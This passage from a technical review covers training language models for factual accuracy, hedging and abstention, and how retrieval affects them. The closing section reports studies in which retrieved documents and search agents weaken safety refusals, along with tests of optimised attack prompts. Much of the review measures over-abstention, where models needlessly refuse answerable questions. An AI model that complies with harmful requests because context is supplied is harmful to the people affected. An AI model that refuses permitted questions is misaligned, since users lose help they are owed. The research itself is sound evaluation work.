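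| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 85.2 | 62.2 |

The binary reward clearly did better overall, though IFEval fell by 2.0 points, and by 1.4 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Training stopped early if any skill score dropped by more than 10%, so these tests helped decide which model to keep. A developer who does the same should reserve some tests for the final check. The large fall in AlpacaEval under the VeriScore reward is consistent with the previous table, where rewarding accuracy without a relevance judge also lowered the win rate.

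Luo and colleagues later retested both approaches using $F_1$, which falls when answers lose detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. But Qwen3-8B stayed between 65.2 and 65.8, and Qwen3-4B fell by almost a point. Their own method, which raised Qwen3-8B to 70.6, has the model mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then build the answer mainly from the reliable steps. A gain in accuracy on one model may not be a gain on another once the score includes detail.

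### Penalties for saying too little

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* combines an all-or-nothing accuracy reward with a penalty for answers with little detail. A fully supported answer earns 1, but loses up to 0.2 if a judge finds it contains only the minimum. An answer with one unsupported claim starts from 0, so the penalty gives the model little incentive to risk adding another fact.

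The published claim counts and accuracies let us calculate what Qwen3-4B gained and lost per answer.

| Test | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a supplied document) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact (detailed questions on many topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FActScore biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

The biographies improved in both respects. On LongFact, where about 90% of the claims were already true, the model lost 6 true claims and about 2 false ones. Training like this is most useful where a model makes many mistakes, and it can remove more true claims than false ones where the model is already reliable.

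The answer-level accuracy in the same study is harder to interpret because it counts a refusal as correct. The trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the biography questions. Refusal also depended on an explicit instruction to say "I don't know", so the paper recommends putting that instruction in the system prompt.

The team tried two other ways to keep answers informative. Rewarding the model for matching its original number of claims made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The team also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this didn't noticeably increase the number of claims.

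In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should cover. They compared a reward for support, a reward for coverage, and a mixture of the two with a small bonus for relevance. The first three columns give Qwen3-4B's results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges. The last column gives its win rate against another model on creative writing.

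| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score (0 to 1) | Claims | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 | 21% |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 | 11% |
| Coverage only | 25% | 0.85 | 28 | 38% |
| Mixture | 58% | 0.75 | 15 | 29% |

The mixture gives half its weight to support and adds the coverage score even when a claim is unsupported, so one mistake doesn't cancel the credit for everything else. Training with it improved on the original model in every column. With a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the mixture produced about the same share of supported answers as the support-only reward (77% against 76%) and a much higher coverage score (0.70 against 0.42). Lost detail therefore results partly from how the developer writes the reward.

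The creative-writing column shows that rewarding support alone halved the win rate on tasks where factual accuracy hardly matters, a side effect that a factual test would miss.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage, but builds its checklist from verified facts that the original model could already state. This avoids training the model to state facts it hadn't learned, which was the problem in the FLAME pilot.

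### Check whether hedges carry information

A model can hedge a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. Hedging is useful if the hedges fall mainly on false claims. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, of which 70 are true.

| | Hedged claims | Hedged claims that are true | Unhedged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative hedging | 25 | 10 (40%) | 60 (80%) |
| Blanket hedging | 50 | 35 (70%) | 35 (70%) |

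Both models hedge half of their 30 false claims, so that figure doesn't distinguish them. But only the first model's hedges help readers judge which claims to doubt.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured hedging in five open models on 142 short factual questions. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so hedging was some indication of error. But the wording separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

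Some questions, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", left out essential information. About a third of the models' responses to these questions were requests for clarification. Of the wrong guesses, 27% were hedged, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To run a similar test on long answers, an evaluator can:

1. Split the answers into claims and grade each claim with its hedge removed, so that the wording doesn't influence the grader.
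2. Rate the strength of each hedge separately, without showing the rater whether the claim is true.
3. Calculate the share of true claims at each strength, before and after training.
4. Compare the claims that appear in both versions, to see whether training added hedges to true claims.

If claims marked "probably" are correct as often as claims marked "certainly", readers can't use the hedges to tell which claims are more reliable. If training increases hedging without widening the accuracy gap between hedged and unhedged claims, the model has become more cautious but not more informative.

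Hedge strength is hard to rate consistently. Two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed only moderately at first, and had to reread the definitions and score the answers again. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trains a model to convert hedged sentences into confidence scores and checks the results against human ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedges with confidence levels supplied by language models, so the levels may not match what readers understand.

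The claim checker can also encourage hedging. The grading instructions in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* exempt opinions and disclaimers from fact-checking. A model might learn to replace risky claims with disclaimers, although the study doesn't report whether this happened. Chen, Asai and colleagues noticed their model acknowledging uncertainty in long answers, but they counted abstentions only in short ones. Added hedging is therefore a plausible side effect of this training, but these experiments don't show how common it is.

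### Training models to choose the right hedge

*Linguistic calibration* means matching the strength of a model's wording to how likely its statements are to be right. Much recent work pursues the related goal of *faithful calibration*, which means matching the wording to the model's own confidence. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree.

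The difference matters for the confident errors described earlier. If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace every time it is asked, a firm statement is faithful to its confidence but still wrong. Faithful hedging can warn readers only about mistakes where the model's answers vary.

In 2025, Eikema and colleagues proposed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on hedged answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this made the model's hedges better match its confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues object in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) that the method's simple sentence templates produce repetitive and unnatural text.

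Liu and colleagues handle confidence and wording separately. They first use reinforcement learning to make a model attach a faithful confidence score to each sentence. The reward also covers correctness and how well the scores match actual accuracy, which should limit confident errors. A second model then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores, so a developer can change the style for doctors or schoolchildren without repeating the training. The method preserved accuracy across ten tasks, and people preferred its hedging to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The study compared ways of expressing uncertainty, so it doesn't show that people prefer a hedged answer to a confident one.

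### Helpfulness ratings can undervalue honest doubt

In FLAME, helpfulness training sharply raised the win rate on general instructions but added about 3.5 true and 8.2 false facts to each biography, so only 30% of the extra facts were true. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a language model judge's quality ratings as the reward, the share of false claims in long answers also rose, from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

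Sometimes the judge's instructions cause the problem. Wang and colleagues tell their relevance judge not to focus on factuality, so it is unlikely to favour an answer that includes uncertainty over one that leaves it out. This is reasonable when another part of the reward checks the facts, but the resulting win rate doesn't measure whether honesty made an answer less useful.

However, judges don't always prefer longer answers. The binary reward shortened Qwen3-8B's replies on AlpacaEval and left its ordinary win rate almost unchanged, at 59.3% compared with 59.4%. If the win rate falls, a developer should read the answers, since the cause may be lost detail, irrelevant facts or the judge's dislike of hedging.

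*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) provides better evidence on how readers use hedges. In the study, people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them. When the researchers hedged every incorrect turn and no correct ones, acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% to 74%).

The AI's own uncertainty was a less reliable guide, placing hedges on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall, though neither change was statistically significant. These small samples suggest that readers respond sensibly to well-placed hedges, but that poorly placed ones may make them reject correct answers too.

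A developer can test whether hedges help readers, and whether helpfulness ratings reflect that, by preparing two versions of each answer that differ only in their hedges. One group rates the answers for helpfulness, and another decides which claims to rely on. If the hedged version gets lower ratings but leads people to reject more false claims and few true ones, the raters are marking down useful hedges.

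## Check retrieval for wrong answers and needless abstention

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, so it can add right answers as well as remove wrong ones. Its effect on abstention is harder to predict, and two of the main studies seem to contradict each other.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models abstained less when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Many of the new answers were wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

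*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that retrieval made models abstain more. It tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features that the game's wiki first documented after the retrieval system's documents ended. Models should have abstained on those 300 questions, and did so 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time after one retrieval step. The figure fell to 46.4% when models could request up to two more rounds of documents.

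### Abstention should fall on some questions and rise on others

All the questions Joren and colleagues used had answers, so a developer would want some of the drop in abstention. Gemini's 100% came from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The researchers gave Gemini web pages chosen by hand to support the answers, which provided enough information for about 77% of the questions. It was reasonable for Gemini to abstain before it saw those pages and to answer afterwards.

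Thakur and colleagues also asked 700 questions that the documents could answer. The table averages results across 40 configurations, because they ran some models both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking").

| | No retrieval | One step | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
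| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One retrieval step reduced abstention on the answerable questions from 9.4% to 2.7%, which agrees with the earlier study. Abstention rose on the unanswerable questions, which is also useful. An overall abstention rate would have combined these opposite changes, so an evaluator needs to report the two groups separately.

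Retrieval doesn't always help with unanswerable questions, though. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

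Retrieval's effect on abstention probably depends on the kind of unanswerable question. Some questions in that study left out a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state. A search finds plenty of material about both, but it can't determine which one the user meant. Models were already poor at abstaining on such questions, and search lowered their abstention rate from 27.7% to 22.0%. In the Minecraft test, by contrast, the documents could show the model that something was missing, for example by listing every kind of horse armor except the one in the question.

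### The prompt can change the result

Joren and colleagues told the models to answer using only the search results and to end with "The answer is:". Their prompt didn't mention abstaining. Thakur and colleagues told the models to decline, with a set phrase, if neither the documents nor their own knowledge contained the answer. They gave a similar instruction when there were no documents, so the instruction alone can't explain why retrieval raised correct abstention. But it may have made abstaining easier once a model detected that the answer was missing.

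A stricter instruction has a much larger effect. In a smaller test with one passage per question, Thakur and colleagues told models to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the ordinary prompt, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The passage contained the answer for just 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the strict instruction had to withhold answers it may have known.

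A developer might want that behaviour in a product that must cite a document for every answer, but in a general assistant it would be over-abstention.

### Partly relevant passages encourage guessing

A passage can fail to answer a question in more than one way. Suppose a user asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia. One passage might discuss lovastatin without naming any relevant disease. Another might mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases.

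*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) compared these two cases by asking three models multiple-choice questions, with and without a page of text. Each question included the option "Not enough information to tell". A page that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while a page that mentioned only the family raised it by 14.7 points.

The 13.8-point difference consisted of 7.7 points more wrong answers and about 6.1 points more right ones. About 44% of the extra answers were right, well above the 20% expected from picking among five diseases at random, so the family name carried some information. But at a penalty of $L=1$ for a wrong answer, a model should still have abstained on these questions.

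Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 pages that named the exact disease. In one version they replaced its name with the family name, and in the other they deleted the sentence that named it. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the family name, which confirms that the family name itself encourages answering. Wrong answers were 5.1 points higher, so most of the extra answers (about 12 points) must have been right, perhaps because the models already knew more about diseases that the pages named. In a separate test without any page, Qwen2.5-7B got 66% of questions right when the corresponding page named the exact disease, and 40% when it named only the family.

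The effect was 22 points for OLMo 2 and 18 for Granite 3.1, but only 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A similar test about which species eat, infect or pollinate each other gave a pooled effect of 14.3 points. Most of the extra answers in that test were wrong, and accuracy on attempted questions was only 22% to 28% when the page named just the genus or family.

Multiple-choice questions may overstate the harm to real users. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without answer options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the disease family, but 17.5% to 45% of the answers named the family. A family-level answer such as "Lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia" is true, and many users would find it more helpful than an abstention, so evaluators should label it separately from a wrong guess at the specific disease.

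None of the simple fixes that Rayeed and colleagues tried worked well:

- Confidence was a poor guide on family-only pages, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72. All five models they tested chose a kind of bacterial pneumonia for the drug moxifloxacin after reading a page that mentioned only pneumonia, and some did so with almost complete confidence.
- A larger version of Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, was no more accurate on attempted questions than the 7-billion version (58% against 59%).
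- An instruction to abstain when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15 points on those pages. It also raised it by 9 points on pages that named the exact disease, and lost 6 points of right answers there.

### More retrieval can bring back the wrong answers

Partly relevant passages may also explain why repeated retrieval lowered correct abstention in the Minecraft test. Thakur and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B about the "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the game's developers added after the period covered by the documents. The model correctly abstained after one retrieval step. After more rounds, it found a page about the Magma Cube, misidentified this as another name for the Sulfur Cube, and described three sizes instead of the Sulfur Cube's twelve archetypes.

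The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because repeated retrieval changed the search queries, the amount of text and the prompts at once. The amount of text seems to matter by itself. For eleven models, retrieving ten passages instead of five in a single step lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. Repeated retrieval lowered it further, to 44.9%.

Better search tools didn't prevent the problem either. Thakur and colleagues added a model that rewrote the queries and another that reordered the results by relevance. Across twelve models, average correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Correct abstention fell in all twelve, but most of the individual drops were too small to be statistically significant. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let o4-mini search up to 19 times. Its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches,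 but its correct abstention kept falling.

A developer can estimate whether additional rounds of retrieval are worthwhile from the share of users' questions that are unanswerable. In the Minecraft test, additional rounds added 0.8 right answers per 100 answerable questions and 10 unsupported answers or premise denials per 100 unanswerable ones. If each of those errors does as much harm as a right answer does good, additional rounds do more good than harm only when less than about a tenth of questions are unanswerable. The balance could differ for questions that need facts from several documents, where a second search may be essential.

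### Count premise denials separately

One Minecraft question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the documents ended in March 2025, and the wiki's page about this item appeared in July. The documents the models received covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up a value of 8.

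Qwen's reply is a premise denial because nothing in the documents ruled the item out. A player holding the armor would notice the mistake, but an automated system that used the reply as input might not.

Retrieval reduced premise denials from 32.4% to 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions, but denials remained common in some model families. Qwen3.5 models correctly abstained on 35% of these questions after one retrieval step, compared with 70% for Command A. If denials counted as abstentions, the rates would be almost the same, at 74% and 72%.

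This choice also affects the measured benefit of retrieval. When denials count as abstentions, one retrieval step raised the rate from 49.5% to 70.2%, a gain of 21 points instead of 39. The improvement remained clear, and additional rounds still lowered the rate.

The effect of thinking depends even more on whether premise denials count as abstentions. Without retrieval, when denials didn't count, turning thinking on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points across 13 models. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the average fall disappeared when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions. With retrieval, thinking had no clear average effect when denials didn't count, because it helped most Qwen3 models and hurt most of the others.

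The prompts in this experiment included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' documents. Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether such a warning would help, but a developer could easily do so by adding the date of the document collection to the prompt and comparing premise denials before and after.

### Irrelevant documents can cause needless abstention

Zhou and colleagues simulated retrieval that finds nothing useful by giving Qwen-2.5-7B ten irrelevant documents with each question. Over-abstention rose from zero without documents to 35.5% with them. This fits the result above for pages that don't contain the answer, but here the model already had the knowledge it needed.

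R-Tuning, the abstention training described earlier, raised over-abstention with irrelevant documents to 67.8%. The model's calibration, measured by Brier score, improved from 0.245 to 0.191 without documents. It worsened from 0.325 to 0.408 with irrelevant documents, and from 0.079 to 0.127 even when one of the ten documents was helpful. A developer who checked calibration only without retrieval would have missed this harm.

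Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents in the training prompts so that the model learns how to respond to them. They compared several versions:

- With only irrelevant documents in the training prompts, the target was the right answer if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't.
- With helpful documents, the target was always the right answer.
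- A mixture combined the first kind of example with prompts that contained both helpful and irrelevant documents, for which the target was always the right answer.

We can calculate the outcomes per 100 questions from the published rates. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training | Ten irrelevant documents | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 53 / 36 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
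| R-Tuning | 8 / 20 / 72 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| Irrelevant documents | 33 / 24 / 42 | 64 / 13 / 23 |
| Helpful documents | 40 / 60 / 0 | 83 / 17 / 0 |
| Mixture | 41 / 53 / 6 | 83 / 17 / 0 |

Training with irrelevant documents worked well when retrieval failed. The trained model gave 22 or 23 more right answers than the original and 29 fewer wrong ones, and over-abstention fell to 27%. But when one document was helpful, it gave 22 fewer right answers and only one fewer wrong one. It had learned to abstain on questions outside its own knowledge, and it often did so even when the document contained the answer.

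The mixture avoided most of that loss and almost eliminated over-abstention, but it gave as many wrong answers as the original model when every document was irrelevant. No version was best in both settings, so the choice depends on how often retrieval fails. At a penalty of $L=1$, the version trained with irrelevant documents scores higher than the original only if retrieval finds nothing useful for more than about 29% of questions. In the Minecraft test, the search system found the needed passage for 91% of the answerable questions, and a system that reliable would do better with the original model.

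Another remedy makes this choice while the model is running. Zhou and colleagues measured the model's confidence with and without documents. If the model seemed to know the answer already, they let it answer, and they applied a confidence cut-off only to the remaining questions. When the model was given ten irrelevant documents, this reduced over-abstention from 77% under a simple cut-off to 28% for the original model, and from 46% to 18% for the version trained with irrelevant documents. The model has to answer each question several times with and without documents, and developers have to choose the thresholds using questions like those in their product.

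Models also abstain when the documents do contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25.9% of such questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 21.3%. In a Minecraft example, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded that it would need information on which mobs scare cave spiders, although the first passage stated that armadillos do. Before changing a model to reduce over-abstention, a developer should check whether retrieval failed to find the answer or the model failed to use it.

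### A trade-off frontier shows what an intervention really gained

A model that abstains more usually does better on unanswerable questions and worse on answerable ones. To see whether an intervention does more than make a model abstain more often, we can plot each model's correct abstention rate against the share of answerable questions it attempts. The *trade-off frontier* shows the highest correct abstention rate reached at or above each attempt rate.

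A model moves along the frontier when it gains on one measure by giving up some of the other, and beyond it when it reaches a combination that no model had reached before. For example, suppose that among models that attempt at least 95% of answerable questions, the best abstains correctly on 80% of unanswerable ones. A new model that raises correct abstention to 90% but attempts only 60% of answerable questions may be no improvement, but one that reaches 90% while still attempting 95% clearly would be.

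In the Minecraft test, retrieval improved the whole frontier between attempting answerable questions and abstaining correctly. Among models that attempted at least 95% of answerable questions, the best correct abstention rate was 21.0% without retrieval and 83.3% after one retrieval step. Those two rates came from different models, but 33 of the 40 individual configurations improved on both measures.

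Training models to abstain was much less successful. Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. The 3-billion-parameter version raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7-billion version gave similar results.

The published figures imply that the original 3B model attempted about 98% of answerable questions. If it had abstained at random until it attempted only 43.6% of them, its correct abstention would have risen to about 71%. The Trust-Align model reached 89.3%, so it learned something about which questions lacked an answer. But it was poor at choosing which answerable questions to skip. The original model scored 43.2% on the skipped questions, not far below its overall 49.1%.

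The test was demanding for Trust-Align because Thakur and colleagues also gave credit for answers from a model's own knowledge. But this scoring can't explain most of the lost answers, since the documents usually contained the information needed.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves models along the frontier. However, their frontier comes from other models, many of them much larger, so reaching it could still be progress for a small model. A better comparison is with the same model under a more cautious prompt. They made that comparison for Abstain-R1, the reinforcement-learning method from an earlier section:

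| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 35.7% | about 98% |
| Abstain-R1's prompt, no training | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1's prompt and training | 87.7% | 73.1% |

The prompt alone produced most of the gain and nearly all of the drop in attempts. Training then raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points, which is a good trade-off. A developer who compared the trained model only with the first row would have credited training with much of the prompt's effect.

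Joren and colleagues improved the trade-off between wrong answers and needless abstention without retraining the model. They combined the model's stated or estimated confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the documents were sufficient, and had the model abstain when the combined score was too low. They didn't have it abstain whenever the documents were insufficient, because models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, using the combined score instead of confidence alone raised the accuracy of those answers by more than 5 points. The combined score gave no benefit for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where the model got few questions right.

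They also trained Mistral 7B with "I don't know" as the target for 20% of examples. On MuSiQue, the trained model abstained on about 2% of questions, down from 12% before training, and gave more wrong answers. Training a model on "I don't know" examples doesn't guarantee that it will abstain more.

### Abstention is weak protection against misleading documents

A document can also give a clear but wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the right name, date or number with a plausible wrong one. For example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a song. Each altered passage appeared alongside four that didn't contain the answer.

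Setiawan tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of questions whose evidence was missing. When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of questions on average, ranging from 14% to 74% across the models and question sets. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

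The table compares five approaches. For each model, the last column covers the questions that model answered correctly when given good documents and the simple abstention instruction, so that instruction scores zero by definition.

| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good documents | Right answers withheld with good documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
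| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the model's answer without documents | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the documents against that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The simple instruction had a cost that its zero hides. Of the answers it removed when the documents were good, 46% had been right.

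In the fourth approach, the model answered once with documents and once without them, and abstained if the answers disagreed and it was confident in the one given without documents. This greatly reduced answers based on misleading passages, but it also withheld half of the answers the model would have got right. Such a check undermines retrieval, which is often meant to correct or update what the model learned in training. The fifth approach used a separate model to look for contradictions and withheld fewer right answers, but it failed when the model's memory and the altered passage contained the same error.

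I think Setiawan's scoring is somewhat harsh, because it treats any answer as a failure even when nothing in the documents shows that they are wrong. Without documents, the models answered only about 12% of these questions correctly. A careful person given the same five passages would often make the same mistake. Still, the results show that telling a model to check for sufficient evidence doesn't reliably catch false evidence. Setiawan suggests comparing several passages or running a second, independent search, but the study tested neither. The models were small, so larger ones may do better.

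### Make several tests from one passage

A developer can use one question and its supporting passage to test most of these problems. The edits used by Rayeed and colleagues and by Setiawan give four versions:

1. The original passage, where the model should answer.
2. The passage with the answer deleted, where the model should abstain unless it already knows the answer.
3. The passage with a broader category in place of the answer, where the model should give the category or abstain, unless it knows the specific answer.
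4. The passage with a plausible wrong answer, where the developer should record whether the model repeats the error, corrects it or abstains.

The developer can also ask each question without documents to find out what the model already knew. The test needs some questions about recent additions to the subject, because edited passages about familiar things won't reveal whether the model denies a question's premise. The developer should then repeat the test with the product's own search system, because the passages it retrieves may be partly relevant in ways the edited ones aren't.

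## Check whether retrieval weakens safety refusals

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model retrieved documents, can make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the documents come from a trusted collection with little harmful material, such as Wikipedia. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models complied markedly more often when given the passages.

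In 94.7% of cases, none of the five retrieved passages contained a harmful answer, so the passages themselves were rarely the source of the harm. The table shows how often five of the models complied with harmful requests, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

| Model | No documents | All passages safe | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
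| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Llama-3-8B's overall rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. If safe passages had left its behaviour unchanged, the rate would have been about 2%.

An, Zhang and Dredze read a sample of the harmful replies that models gave when the retrieved passages were safe. Sometimes the model took information written to explain or counter a harm and used it to help the user cause that harm. At other times it added details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that a request to summarise sources is too different from the examples in safety training to trigger a refusal, but they didn't test this.

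Some of the increase may be less serious than it sounds, because the 16 risk categories include political campaigning and tailored financial advice. In those categories, a judge might flag a fairly ordinary summary of an encyclopedia article but would have nothing to flag in an outright refusal.

### Agents that search for themselves

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents that decide whether to search. They built the agents on five small models, including GPT-4o-mini. They also tried a safety prompt, an instruction to consider ethical and legal concerns before each search and to check the answer afterwards. These are the average refusal rates across the five models on two sets of harmful requests.

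| System | XSTest (unsafe prompts) | SafeArena (harmful web tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia agent | 80% | 63% |
| Wikipedia agent, safety prompt | 85% | 72% |
| First web agent | 78% | 61% |
| First web agent, safety prompt | 86% | 70% |
| Second web agent | 83% | 60% |
| Second web agent, safety prompt | 87% | 75% |

The safety prompt recovered about one-third to two-thirds of the lost refusals, but it wasn't reliable for individual models. GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent refused fewer of the XSTest prompts with the safety prompt (76%) than without it (85%).

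When retrieval leads a model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused, the answer isn't always harmful. On a five-point safety scale, where a 4 means the reply contains nothing harmful, the Wikipedia agents averaged 4.5 on XSTest, down from 4.9 without retrieval. On SafeArena, the average fell from 4.5 to 4.0. Averages like these can still include a few very harmful replies.

For harmful requests, Yu and colleagues overstate their findings when they also conclude that agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have had their refusal mechanism removed. In the main experiment, every agent refused these requests more often than the uncensored version of the same model, though sometimes only slightly. A Llama agent with a different search method did refuse less often than its uncensored version (36% of SafeArena tasks against 54%).

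Retrieving a single document caused most of the change, and neither more documents nor a more accurate search made much further difference. Larger models changed less. On SafeArena, the refusal rate fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma model and from 91% to 70% for the largest. But the agents also had instructions to search and summarise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the instructions.

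Training a search agent to answer questions more accurately can further weaken its refusals. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen-2.5-7B complied with the harmful instructions in StrongREJECT. The rate was 14% without retrieval, 27% when the model chose whether to search, and 51% when the system always added documents. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions raised the searching agent's rate from 27% to 36%.

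Filtering out unsafe documents barely lowered the rate (to 35%), and blocking unsafe searches lowered it only a little more (to 31%). Adding harmful requests to the training, with rewards for safe searches and for safe, helpful replies, lowered it to 0.2% with no loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. This was partly because the agent searched on 5% of the harmful instructions instead of 69%. Zhan and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look alarming, so the agent may also have started refusing more of those.

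### Four conditions separate the causes

Retrieval could weaken refusals by supplying the harmful answer, by surrounding the question with related material, or just by making the prompt longer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separate these by asking each of 346 harmful questions in four conditions:

1. **No documents.**
2. **Random:** harmless documents on unrelated subjects.
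3. **On-topic:** documents on the subject of the question that don't answer it.
4. **Answer-bearing:** a document that contains all or part of the answer.

The researchers supply the documents directly, so a poor search system can't make a model look safe. The table shows the share of replies that contained the requested information. For comparison, the last column shows each model's accuracy on a separate set of harmless questions, with documents that contain the answers.

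| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic | Answer-bearing | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% | 87.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% | 84.4% |

When the context contained the answer, Llama and Phi gave it far less often for harmful questions than for harmless ones. Qwen was equally accurate on both, so its safety training gave almost no protection here.

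These results support the warning that a model that is safe without retrieval may not be safe with it. Three automated judges also rated the replies for harmfulness. By majority vote, Qwen was the third safest of the five models when given no documents, but the least safe when given documents that contained the answer. An, Zhang and Dredze also optimised attack prompts to defeat Llama-3-8B's refusals without documents, and most of these prompts failed once the model had documents. A developer who tests a model with retrieval using attacks optimised without it could therefore underestimate the risk.

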